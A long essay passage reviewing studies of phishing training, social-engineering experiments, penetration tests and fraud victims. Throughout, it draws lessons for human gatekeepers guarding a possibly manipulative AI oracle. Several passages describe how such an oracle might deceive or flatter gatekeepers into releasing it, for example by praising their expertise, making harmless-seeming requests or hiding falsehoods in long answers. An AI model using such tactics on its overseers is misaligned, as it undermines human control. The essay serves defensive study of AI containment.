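The most detailed of these studies is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. It followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, through eight monthly campaigns in 2023. The hospital had randomly assigned them to five groups of roughly 3,950 people. Anyone in the control group who clicked on the link saw an ordinary error page that did not mention phishing. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw either a page of written tips or an interactive exercise with questions to answer. Each kind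 of lesson came in a general version and a version tailored to the message that had just fooled the reader.

The hospital used ten different messages and varied the order in which people received them, so the researchers could separate the effect of a lesson from the effect of a particular message. They counted any click on the link as a failure.

| Subject of the message | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked (lowest and highest of the four groups) |
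|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.6% | 6.4% to 7.5% |
| Shared medical file | 9.9% | 8.5% to 9.4% |
| Document on Docusign | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic or parking ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
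| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Averaged over the ten messages, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. With so many people in the experiment, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance, but it makes little practical difference. An attacker who sent the vacation message instead of the Outlook one would have raised his success rate across the whole staff from 1.8% to 30.8%, a change about 17 times as large as the one training produced. Training did almost nothing to stop people falling for the vacation message. It also isn't obvious beforehand which message will work well. The enrolment and vacation messages both concerned staff benefits, but the vacation message fooled four times as many people.

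The annual course did no better. Employees took it on their own schedules, so in any month some had just finished it and others were overdue. Ho and colleagues found that the time since the course made no significant difference to whether someone failed a simulated phishing test. The hospital required everyone to take the course, so there was no group without it for comparison, and the result doesn't prove that the course was worthless. But in earlier studies, people's scores on security quizzes rose after a course and fell back within four or five months. If the hospital's course had given protection that faded like this, people who had taken it recently should have done better.

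The results were poor partly because few people studied the embedded lessons. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to be the cause, since people were about as likely to complete a later lesson as their first. The lessons also reached only those who clicked, about a tenth of the staff in a typical month, although more than half clicked at least once over the eight months.

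People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than people who received one and didn't finish it. But they chose whether to finish, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. People who finished a page of written tips did no better than those who abandoned it, though they should have if finishers were simply more careful. This evidence is not conclusive, because finishing the written page took only a click, while the interactive exercise required an answer to every question. The people who completed the exercise may have been unusually conscientious, and the researchers accept that the benefit might not extend to everyone else.

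### Other trials with an untrained group

A single hospital could be unusual, but the other controlled trials are no more encouraging. In an earlier randomised experiment, Caputo and colleagues sent three simulated phishing messages to 1,359 people and gave some of them a written lesson. Ho and colleagues report that the trained and untrained groups did not differ significantly.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, got a worse result. They followed 14,733 employees of a company of more than 56,000 people for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing messages. They recorded clicks but focused on dangerous actions, such as typing a password into a fake login page. A random half of the participants saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous. The page explained the mistake and offered an optional video and quizzes. That half went on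 to do something dangerous 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the other half.

The lesson may have backfired because it made people feel protected. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought a security system had just stopped a real attack. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because only 151 of the 1,000 people asked gave complete answers. The harm was small, at about one extra dangerous action per 100 messages. The lessons had opposite effects at the hospital and the company, but both effects were very small.

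The same research group later tried to find out which part of embedded training has any effect. A lesson teaches people something, but it also reminds them that phishing exists and that someone is checking. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland, who each received three simulated messages over six weeks. When employees typed login details into a fake page, some saw the usual lesson. Others got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group heard nothing.

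Among people who had failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group failed all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the lesson and 1.5% of those who got the warning. The lesson and the warning worked about equally well against dangerous actions, and the warning worked slightly better against clicks. The content of the lesson therefore seems to have added nothing beyond the reminder. The counts of people who failed all three tests are very small, though, with ten in the control group and one in the lesson group.

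Interviews with 25 employees, most of whom had failed at least two tests, supported this reading. Almost none had studied the lesson. The few who had studied it said they already knew what was in it, and they could describe the usual signs of phishing quite well. They had fallen for the messages because they had a lot of email to get through and weren't thinking about phishing. They valued the tests as reminders to be careful.

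Training can't work if people skip it, which is a good objection to the hospital study, but compulsory training has not done much better. In the Swiss experiment, people in the warning group who failed twice had to take the course, and afterwards they did no better than similar people who had not taken it. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gordon and colleagues in which a US healthcare system gave an intensive compulsory course to staff who had failed at least five tests in two years. These staff still failed more often than other staff on the next five tests. This doesn't show that the course failed, because they had been much easier to fool beforehand and may have improved.

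Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training more directly, on 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. One group watched videos and took a quiz. Another watched the same videos and then practised on example phishing messages. A small control group had no training until the study was over. Within three months of the course, everyone received one simulated phishing message. Neither course significantly reduced clicks or increased reports to the security team. The size of the control group makes it easier to miss a modest benefit, but the measured effects were negligible.

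Rozema and Davis also graded each message with the Phish Scale, NIST's method for rating how hard a phishing message is to detect. The rating depends on how many visible clues the message contains, such as spelling mistakes or odd links, and how well its story fits the recipient's ordinary work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy messages and 15.0% of the hard ones. As at the hospital, click rates depended more on the message than on training.

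### Studies in which failures fell

Several studies do report large improvements, but most of them compare the same workforce early and late in a programme, not trained staff with untrained staff. Their results can therefore reflect differences between the test messages. If the hospital had sent its vacation message in January and its Outlook message in October, the click rate in the untrained control group would have fallen from 31.0% to 1.6%. A manager who had trained everybody would have seen a similar fall and credited the training with cutting failures by about 95%.

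The strongest case for compulsory embedded training comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company throughout 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing message had to complete a short course before resuming work. The share of messages that led to a compromise fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

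We can't tell whether training halved the failure rate, because every employee was in the programme and there was no untrained group for comparison. The 31 messages also varied widely in how many people they fooled. One that imitated a notification from Jira, a program for managing projects, fooled 36% of its recipients, while two others fooled nobody. Even among messages sent to most of the staff, the rate ranged from 0.6% for an encrypted Outlook message to 10.8% for a request to update personal information. If the more convincing messages went out disproportionately early in the year, failures would have fallen even if nobody had learned anything. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday and not reading their email.

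Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one message never fell for another, and they credit the immediate feedback. But 70% is roughly what one would expect without any learning. Each employee received at most ten messages, and 5.1% of all the messages succeeded. If everyone had a constant 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten messages, about 78% of those who fell for any would have fallen for only one. That share would be lower if some people were easier to fool than others, as they are in practice.

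The data on new employees are more favourable to training. During hiring periods, new staff made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. Their colleagues may have learned from the programme, or they may just have known better what a normal company message looked like, which new staff would pick up without training.

In *Spotlight on Phishing*, Quinkert, Degeling and Holz of Ruhr University Bochum analysed a much larger dataset of 429,418 simulated messages that a consulting firm had sent to staff at 77 companies between November 2018 and April 2020. Employees clicked on 19.06% of the messages in the first weeks of a campaign and 10.55% of those that followed. The rate fell at 61 of the 77 companies. The consultants were also learning which tricks worked best, and if they used those tricks more often, that should have pushed the click rate up.

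This study also had no untrained group. The consultants adapted messages to each client, and click rates for different combinations of psychological tricks ranged from 3% to 34%, so a change in the mix could have shifted the overall rate substantially. A few large clients also dominated the totals. When every company is weighted equally, the click rate fell from 15.65% to 10.37%, a drop of about a third instead of 45%. Because the data did not identify individuals, the researchers could not check whether the people who clicked early were the ones who improved.

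Other favourable evidence has similar problems. *Evaluating organizational phishing awareness training on an enterprise scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023) describes a controlled experiment at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees. The paper recommends training people before phishing tests, but the timing of the training made no significant difference to clicks, and Ho and colleagues say the study lacked a true control group. They also describe a study by Siadati and colleagues that dealt better with differences between messages, because 19,000 employees received random selections from a set of 26. Its statistical model suggested that training helped people recognise persuasive messages, but this result depends on an estimate of how the staff would have done without training, which a randomised control group would have measured directly.

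In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster that seems to describe an earlier stage of their trial, Rozema and Davis (2025) announced that "Training has an impact!" Among about 4,000 employees, interactive training had apparently increased reporting of phishing emails by 37% compared with the control group. But in the full paper, which covered about three times as many people, they found no significant effect on reporting.

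A year of frequent compulsory lessons might still help. The hospital's embedded lessons were optional, and Rozema and Davis tested each person only once after the course. Nobody has yet compared a programme like the one at the holding company with a randomised control group. Until someone does, the trials with control groups are better evidence, and they found little or no benefit.

### Warnings and reports

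Lain and colleagues had much better results with two other measures in their 15-month study. The first was a warning at the top of suspicious-looking messages. They randomly divided employees into three groups of about the same size. Those who saw no warnings did something dangerous 2,994 times, compared with 998 times for those who saw a short warning and 893 for those who saw a longer one that gave reasons. Either kind of warning therefore cut dangerous actions by about two thirds.

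That is a far larger effect than any lesson had in the controlled trials, but it may be overstated. The company put these warnings only on simulated messages, so employees could have learned that a warning meant a test. A warning also helps only if something has already identified the suspicious message. A gatekeeper knows that every answer comes from a potentially manipulative oracle, which is like having the same warning on every email. That might keep him alert, but it wouldn't tell him which answer to distrust.

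The second measure, a button for reporting suspicious messages, produced the strongest positive finding about human readers in any of these studies. Employees reported 11,035 of the simulated messages, or about 9% of those they received, while about 4% led to a dangerous action. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the message, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if an attacker wrote to 100 people at a similar firm, between 8 and 25 would report the message, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes.

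Employees' reports were accurate enough to be useful. On average, 68% correctly identified phishing, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam also count as correct. Software filtered out most of the false alarms, so the company's IT staff had only about one or two decisions to make a day. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months, and they reported more if the company told them when they had been right. Over five months, messages similar to the ones they reported were traced to 252 real phishing campaigns.

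Even a quick report can come after someone has already interacted with the message. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of cases, depending on the training, someone reported a message before anyone in the same training group interacted with it. A company can often limit the damage afterwards, for instance by resetting a stolen password, but releasing an oracle might be irreversible.

A panel of gatekeepers would also be much smaller than a company. If ten people each had a 9% chance of reporting a manipulative answer, and judged it independently, the chance that none of them reported it would be 39%. At Lain and colleagues' company, people who used computers for a wide range of office work reported 22% of the simulated messages. If the ten gatekeepers reported at that rate, the chance would fall to 8%. A project could lower it further by hiring people who report readily, since 71% of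 the company's participants never reported anything. It could also require everyone to stop work after a single report.

Deciding whether a report is right is harder. An IT department can usually find out fairly quickly where a suspicious link leads by following it. If a gatekeeper suspects that one step in an oracle's long scientific argument is false, experts might need months to find out. At the company, about half of the reports about messages other than tests concerned harmless email, which was tolerable because each report took little time to check. A similar share of false alarms about an oracle could make the oracle almost useless, and the people running the project would be tempted to tell gatekeepers to report less.

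### Training gatekeepers

The clearest lesson for gatekeepers is that the manipulator's choice of message can matter much more than the recipient's training. The project would choose the training but not the oracle's messages. The hospital picked its messages from a commercial library and sent the same ones to thousands of people, whereas an oracle could write for a particular gatekeeper and learn from his questions what he finds convincing. The hospital's staff fell for only about 2% of the Outlook messages, and a gatekeeper might likewise fall for only 2% of the false answers in his training. That would be reassuring only if the oracle could do no better than the people who wrote those answers.

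Still, the click rates themselves do not apply to gatekeepers. The people Lain and colleagues interviewed mostly knew how to recognise phishing but were busy with something else. A gatekeeper's whole job is to examine what the oracle writes, so he should be much less likely to fail through distraction. Phishing tests are better evidence of which details he might overlook in a long answer than of whether he would resist a good argument that had his full attention.

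Gatekeepers could also have far more training than any of these employees. Many of the hospital's staff spent no more than a few seconds on a lesson. In laboratory studies, where volunteers have spent up to 15 minutes on a lesson, training has usually helped people identify phishing, at least for a while. A project could train gatekeepers full time for months. It could then hide false answers among the real ones throughout their careers, explain every mistake, and dismiss anyone who made too many. The Swiss experiment suggests that the constant reminders from these tests might help more than the explanations.

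Nobody has tried training this intensive on office staff, so the phishing studies don't show how much it could achieve. But a gatekeeper who did well could become overconfident, as some employees who saw a training page apparently did. Humans or weaker machines would also have to write the false answers, because the project couldn't trust the oracle to write its own tests.

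## When a person works on a person: pretexting studies and penetration tests

Many of the people who failed phishing tests were hurrying through their email and barely looked at the message that fooled them. Inattention is a weaker explanation when someone hands a key to a visitor or follows a caller's instructions for several minutes. Experiments with live manipulators are therefore closer to a gatekeeper's situation than phishing tests are. They are also much smaller, because each attempt takes a researcher's time.

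### Strangers asking for keys and favours

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya, Pieters and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 university employees to ask for their office keys, following a script. Of the employees who had received no preparation, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had already been through an awareness campaign about social engineering. Jan-Willem Bullée's later summary, CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, gives a slightly lower rate for unprepared staff, 59%.

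The campaign cut compliance by about 25 percentage points, whereas the hospital's phishing lessons cut failures by less than two. But the building was still not secure, because more than a third of the staff gave a stranger their keys even after the campaign.

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues from the same research group had four bachelor's students call 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, from PhD candidates to associate professors. The caller said that the researcher's computer was sending out spam and offered to help fix it by having them download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. One or two weeks earlier, some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests.

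Of the 26 people in the unwarned group, 12 ran the program. Only one of the 11 people warned by leaflet a week earlier did, but six of the 11 warned two weeks earlier did. Taken at face value, these results mean that the leaflet gave strong protection that disappeared within two weeks.

Those numbers are shaky, however. The researchers put people who had forgotten getting the material in the unwarned group. People who remember a security leaflet are probably more careful than people who don't, so this could make the leaflet look more effective than it was. The groups were also tiny. If two more people in the one-week group had run the program, its rate would have been 27% instead of 9%. Even if the protection does fade that fast, a project could remind its gatekeepers every week.

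### Warned shoppers and students

A warning can fail even when it comes just before the request. For *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017) asked people in the shopping district of a Dutch town for an email address and nine digits of their 18-digit bank account number. About 79% gave the email address and 44% gave the digits. The researchers had first reminded some shoppers of the dangers of cyber-attacks and warned others not to disclose personal information, but neither measure reduced disclosure. However, half an account number is of little use to a thief, and some shoppers may have reasonably judged a polite researcher with a questionnaire harmless.

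In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson gave students at the University of California, Irvine, a much more specific warning, that a scam call would come within three months, and got their consent to it. The callers then posed as staff from the registrar, the parking office or the computing department, and each asked for one piece of personal information. Of the 186 students they reached, 58 (31%) gave it.

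| What the caller asked for | Calls | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 44 | 33 (75%) |
| Postal address | 33 | 17 (52%) |
| Computer's IP address | 18 | 4 (22%) |
| Car licence plate | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| Social Security number | 58 | 1 (2%) |
| Driver's licence number | 17 | 0 |

The overall figure of 31% overstates how careless the students were. Email and postal addresses made up 50 of the 58 successes, and anyone could look up most students' email addresses in the campus directory. For the other four items, the callers succeeded eight times in 109 calls, or about 7%. Every student had been warned, so we can't tell how much of this caution came from the warning. The students were about as likely to comply in the third month as in the second, but if the warning's effect faded within a couple of weeks, as the Twente leaflet's seemed to, it would have been gone before the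 first call.

The students protected information they knew was sensitive, so a competent oracle would ask a gatekeeper for something that seemed as harmless as an email address.

### Recorded calls

Live callers are expensive, so *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) used an automatic dialler to play recorded messages to 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University. None of the staff knew about the study. Each of the ten versions of the call went to 300 phones. Some claimed to come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and others from an invented university payroll office. All eventually asked for the last four digits of the listener's Social Security number.

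Someone entered digits in 148 cases. In 37 of these, the person later said the call had not convinced them, which leaves 111 people who may have been tricked, or 3.7% of the phones called. This is far below the 46% in the unwarned Twente group, but the rates aren't comparable because most of the recorded calls reached voicemail, while the Twente researchers counted only people who answered and talked to a caller. Of the 256 people at Arizona State who pressed 1 to hear more, 43% may have been tricked, although people who press 1 are already more trusting than those who hang up.

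The success rate ranged from 0.3% to 10.3% depending on the version. The choice of story mattered a great deal, as did the choice of phishing message at the hospital.

Even when some staff recognise an attack, their warning may not reach everyone who needs it. Staff at the journalism school identified the calls as a scam within three hours and warned the school's employees by email less than two hours later. However, they didn't tell the university's help desk, which the researchers had briefed to handle reports.

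### Nurses who obeyed an unknown doctor

Office workers and students have little practice at refusing strangers, but nurses have strict rules about who can order medicine. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested whether nurses on real hospital wards would follow those rules. A man the nurse had never met phoned, said he was a doctor, and told her to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the drug's label. Hospital rules barred nurses from taking such orders by phone. Of the 22 nurses, 21 were on their way to give the drug, which was harmless, when an observer stopped them.

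Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The others had not noticed. A gatekeeper could fail in either way. He might overlook a dangerous step in a long answer, or he might see it but conclude that the mistake must be his own because the oracle knows far more chemistry than he does.

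Other nurses who only read about the situation did not expect many of their colleagues to comply, and neither did several of the investigators, according to a teaching text from the science publisher JoVE. This is another sign that asking people how they would react to a manipulator is a poor way to find out.

A 1977 replication by Rank and Jacobson had a very different result. The caller again ordered an overdose, but the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, and they were free to talk to each other. Only two of 18 obeyed, according to the student revision notes in Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*. The caller also used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, which should have made them more willing to obey.

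The replication changed several things at once and took place 11 years later, so it can't show which change made the difference. JoVE attributes the difference to the chance to discuss the order. Gatekeepers could easily be given the same chance, though Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box game specifically prohibited it. Familiarity is harder to arrange, since people want an oracle for questions they can't answer themselves.

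### What made the pretexts work

Professional social engineers rely heavily on claims of authority. In *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks*, Bullée and his colleagues (2018) analyzed 74 successful attacks from four books written by social engineers. Of the six common principles of persuasion they looked for, they found authority considerably more often than any other. But the writers don't say how often the same tricks failed, so this shows what they like to use, not what works best.

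Authority mattered less in the experiments. Half of the visitors who asked for keys claimed authority, but this made no significant difference to how many keys they got. At Arizona State, two versions of the IRS call fooled 0.5% of those called, while two otherwise similar versions from the supposed payroll office fooled 6.5%. If power alone were persuasive, the IRS calls should have fooled more people, because the IRS can take people to court and a payroll office can't. Staff who saw through the IRS call mostly said that the IRS doesn't make calls like that. Those who believed the payroll call said they wanted to be paid, or that the call had come to a work phone they trusted.

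A plausible routine therefore seems to matter more than rank. Harris and colleagues found something similar when their callers posed as the parking office and succeeded just three times in 50. Only 62% of the students they called had a car. These callers also did badly partly because they never asked for anything as harmless as an email address. After allowing for that, the odds of success were still about three times as high for callers posing as the registrar and four times as high for those posing as the computing department. Hofling's doctor may also owe much of his success to routine, since nurses carry out doctors' orders all day.

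The effect of urgency is harder to judge because the Arizona State researchers had no non-urgent calls for comparison. Every recorded call was worded as urgent, even the one about a bonus. They found no significant difference between threats and rewards. The Twente callers applied gentler pressure, saying the problem would take two or three minutes to fix and offering to do it "together right away".

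None of these experiments measured how awkward it is to refuse, but that awkwardness probably explains much of the compliance. An employee who wants to keep her keys has to tell a polite visitor to his face that she doesn't trust him. The Twente callers made refusing even more awkward by saying that there was nothing to be ashamed of and that they had already helped three other people that morning. Noticing that something is wrong doesn't help much if saying no still feels rude. In one of the calls that Harris and colleagues recorded, a student asked why the caller needed his IP address, which suggests that he was suspicious, and then gave it anyway.

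A gatekeeper would not have to face a visitor in person, and an oracle might find it hard to impersonate anyone. But after a year of friendly and useful answers, the gatekeeper might feel awkward about accusing the oracle of lying. A project could reduce this pressure by giving nobody on the panel permission to grant requests for more access, so that turning one down is no more personal than a bank clerk's refusal to open the vault.

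### How much preparation helps

*How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullée and Junger, 2020) combined 19 studies covering 23,146 people. Some interventions worked very well and others had no effect. The same researchers explain in a Dutch article, *Social engineering* (2020), that the more effective ones were relatively intensive and had a specific focus. An hour of practice at refusing one particular trick should therefore do more good than a leaflet about fraud in general.

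*Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a University of Twente student's analysis of studies published from 2015 to 2021, found an average benefit of 0.503 standard deviations, usually called a medium effect. By a common conversion, if 30% of untrained people fell for a trick, about 15% of trained people would.

Halving the failure rate would be much better than what the controlled workplace trials of phishing training achieved. The average may be too optimistic, since it combines very different kinds of studies and researchers tend to publish interventions that worked more often than ones that didn't. It also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The Twente telephone experiment tested this directly, but with only 11 people at each interval.

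The advantage of a specific focus applies to one part of a gatekeeper's job, which is refusing dangerous requests. A project can list the requests he must never grant, such as a network connection or permission to run unchecked code, and drill him on each of them. It can't do the same for false answers, because an oracle could hide a falsehood in an answer on any subject.

### Official covert tests

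Governments also send people to test their own guards. In 2000, investigators from what is now the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, posed as police officers with fake badges and tried to enter 19 federal sites and two airports. They got into 18 of these on the first visit and the other three on the second. Nobody challenged their credentials. The guards' job was to control access, but they exempted apparent police officers from the usual checks.

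A later GAO test shows how an independent check can stop a convincing deception. In 2007 the agency reported that its investigators had invented a company and applied for a licence to buy radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted it without visiting the company, which had no premises. When the investigators made a similar application in Maryland, state officials said they would need to inspect the site, and the investigators withdrew. Maryland's procedure required officials to check something outside the applicants' story, so they didn't have to recognise that the story was false. Reproducing an oracle's result without reading its explanation would be the same kind of check.

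The best-known results come from airport screening, but they are weaker evidence about persuasion. According to press reports in 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The inspector general responsible for the tests later blamed a mixture of technology, procedures and human error. No persuasion is involved when a scanner doesn't detect a weapon or an officer misses it on the screen. The 96% failure rate is some evidence of how well people search for rare threats, which a gatekeeper would also have to do, but it shouldn't be counted as a rate of giving in to manipulation.

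### Help desks

Help-desk staff are perhaps the closest office equivalent to a gatekeeper. They decide whether a caller is really an employee before resetting a password, and criminals target them for this reason. In 2023 an intruder got into the network of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. Clorox later sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, for about $380 million. It alleged that the intruder had called and asked for new login details, and that the staff had provided them without checking the caller's identity. Cognizant denied responsibility, saying that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of services that did not include security.

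In 2025 criminals disrupted the British retailer Marks & Spencer for months. Its chairman told Members of Parliament that the criminals had got in through a sophisticated impersonation involving a third party.

Cases like these show that people whose job includes checking identities can be fooled, with very expensive results. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody publishes the number of fraudulent calls that help desks turn away. They also show how a help desk's duty to get people back to work can undermine its identity checks, since an employee who questions every caller will have a long queue and a lot of complaints. Gatekeepers would be under similar pressure, because their employers would have built the oracle to get answers from it.

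### Why testers nearly always get in

Security firms often say that their testers can get into almost any building. This can be true even if most employees would turn a tester away, because the tester needs only one person to say yes.

The results of the key experiment illustrate how large the difference is. Suppose a tester asks five employees for their keys and each decides independently. If 62.5% of unprepared employees would agree, the tester has a 99% chance of getting at least one key. If an awareness campaign lowers that rate to 37%, the chance is still 90%. The campaign prevents many individual mistakes but makes the building hardly any safer.

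Choosing the right target makes the tester's job even easier. If nine people in an office of ten would each give in 5% of the time and the tenth would give in 80% of the time, the average is 12.5%, but a tester who knows whom to ask will succeed 80% of the time. Testers can also try again, as the GAO's investigators did at three sites. A penetration test therefore overstates how easy it is to fool a typical employee, though it may be quite accurate about how easy it is to break into the organisation.

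Which of these figures applies to gatekeepers depends on whether one gatekeeper can release the AI alone. If so, the tester's figure is the relevant one. If release required three people to agree, the individual rate would be the right place to start. With each having an independent 37% chance of giving in, the chance that all three would is only about 5%.

Reporting can also lower an attacker's chance of success. In the example with the keys, the tester could keep asking because the people who refused him did nothing else. If half of them had called security, and a single call was enough to stop him, his chance of getting a key from the prepared staff would have fallen from 90% to 54%, even though each employee was still just as likely to give in.

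## Do expertise and warnings protect people? Evidence from fraud

People who lose money to fraud often have time to think. An investment swindle can take weeks of phone calls, and the victim has to listen to the offer, believe it and send the money. Fraud is therefore a better test than phishing of whether knowledge and warnings, which a gatekeeper would probably have, protect someone who is paying attention.

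### Victims who knew more than average

The best-known evidence that knowledge may not protect people comes from the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006). NASD oversaw American stockbrokers, as its successor FINRA does now. Researchers phoned 165 victims of investment or lottery fraud and 150 randomly chosen people over 45. They had confirmed that every victim had lost at least $1,000, so they did not have to rely on people's own accounts of whether they had been cheated.

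The investment victims knew more about investing than the other groups, although the researchers had expected them to know less. On eight questions, such as what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise, they got 58% right, compared with 41% for the non-victims and 32% for the lottery victims. Many of the non-victims might never have invested, so the researchers also looked at 73 who probably had. That group got 48% right, still fewer than the investment victims, but the gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

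These scores don't show that knowledge made the victims easier to fool, because the victims took the test after losing their money and may have learned from the loss. About 73% of them knew that mutual funds do not guarantee a return, compared with 55% of the likely investors. But only 34% knew that spreading money across several investments reduces risk, slightly fewer than among the likely investors. The percentages also imply that the sample included only 71 investment victims, and it was probably unrepresentative because 78% of the non-victims whom the researchers contacted refused to take part.

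*The psychology of scams* (2009), which University of Exeter psychologists wrote for the UK's consumer regulator, the Office of Fair Trading, concluded that some knowledge of investments can increase the risk of becoming a victim. The report adds less support than it seems to, because for investment fraud it relied on the American study and a few interviews. The interviews do suggest how knowledge might mislead people. One victim had no doubts about an offer involving an alternative fuel, mainly because of years spent working in the industry.

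Other research finds that knowledge helps. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 study by Engels and colleagues in which people who knew more about finance were better at detecting fraud. *When awareness is not enough*, a 2026 paper on Chinese university students, cites earlier findings that people who know too little are more likely to become victims.

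### Why the studies disagree

Part of the answer is that different people fall for different frauds. The American lottery victims were older and poorer than the non-victims, more often lived alone, and knew the least about finance. The investment victims were mostly married men with degrees. A survey that combines the two groups could find that knowledge protects people, harms them or makes no difference, depending on how many of each it includes.

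Surveys of victims also don't separate how likely people are to accept a fraudulent offer from how many offers they get. Suppose 1,000 experienced investors each receive ten fraudulent offers a year and accept one in 500, while 1,000 other people each receive two and accept one in 250. The investors are half as likely to accept any given offer, but as a group they accept 20 a year, while the others accept eight. Anyone who studied only the victims would conclude that experience makes people more likely to fall for fraud.

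Fraud victims do differ from other people in their exposure to fraud. *A MOMENT’S NOTICE* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey by AARP, an American organisation for older people, in which victims had encountered 58% more frauds than people who had not lost money. The American investment victims were also more willing than other people to read material from unknown sales agents or attend a free seminar on investing.

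A better test would compare only people who have received an offer. The FINRA Foundation's *Financial Fraud in the United States* does this by age, and reports that Americans aged 65 and over were 34% more likely than people in their forties to lose money once a fraudster had targeted them. A similar comparison between experts and novices would settle much of the argument about whether knowledge protects people.

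Many victims won't admit they were defrauded, or don't know it. When the NASD researchers asked their confirmed victims, between 20% and 60% admitted they had lost money to fraud, depending on how the question was worded. In a later FINRA Foundation survey, described in InvestmentNews' *Can you spot financial fraud?*, 11% of people said they had lost money when asked about specific kinds of fraud, but defrauded investors still tended not to report themselves as victims.

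If experts are less likely than novices to admit being defrauded, surveys could make knowledge look protective when it isn't. For example, if fraudsters cheated 10% of both groups, but only 30% of the defrauded experts admitted it, compared with 60% of the defrauded novices, a survey would find fraud among 3% of experts and 6% of novices. Nobody knows whether experts are more reluctant to admit a loss, though they would have more reason to be embarrassed by it.

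### How expertise can work against people

As people learn about finance, their confidence may grow faster than their skill at detecting fraud. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) lists overconfidence about financial knowledge as a known risk factor, citing, among others, the same 2020 paper by Engels and colleagues that found knowledge protective. Both can be true, because someone who knows a lot may detect more frauds than a novice but fewer than he thinks, and so take risks that a novice would avoid.

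A fraudster can also exploit the victim's pride. Two members of the NASD research team had described a tactic they call the "expert snare", in which the criminal praises the victim's expertise. The victim then avoids hard questions because they might reveal what he doesn't know. An oracle could easily do this to a gatekeeper. It could tell a chemist that someone with his background will see at once why a certain step is safe. If the chemist doesn't see why, he might not want to admit it.

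The NASD researchers thought the most likely explanation for their results was that financial knowledge and knowledge of persuasion are different skills. An investor can understand bonds and still trust a caller who has spent a month befriending them. The researchers analysed 128 recorded sales calls between criminals and investigators posing as elderly customers. The criminals used an average of 8.6 persuasion tactics per call, and often spent a long time asking investors about their lives so that they could adapt the pitch.

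The British study found that victims reported putting more thought into scams than non-victims did. It suggested that this was because many non-victims throw scams away almost unread. Refusing to engage may be the best defence ordinary people have against fraud, but a gatekeeper can't use it.

### The professionals who trusted Madoff

Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in December 2008, shows that experts can go wrong in their own field. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, paid existing clients with money from new ones, and by the end his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Much of the money he took in came through funds run by professionals who were paid to choose and check investment managers. One firm that ran such funds, Fairfield Greenwich Group, had placed about $7 billion with him.

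Gerri Walsh, the president of FINRA's education foundation, told InvestmentNews that Madoff had offered returns of 12% a year, which she did not consider especially high. The warning sign was that the returns hardly changed when the market did. A novice who had learned to distrust offers of enormous profits would have seen nothing wrong.

Some professionals noticed that Madoff's returns were too steady, but they had an explanation that only someone who understood brokerage could have thought of. Madoff also ran a large brokerage that handled other people's orders, and they suspected that he was illegally trading on what he learned from those orders. That would have made his profits dishonest but real, so the investment looked safe.

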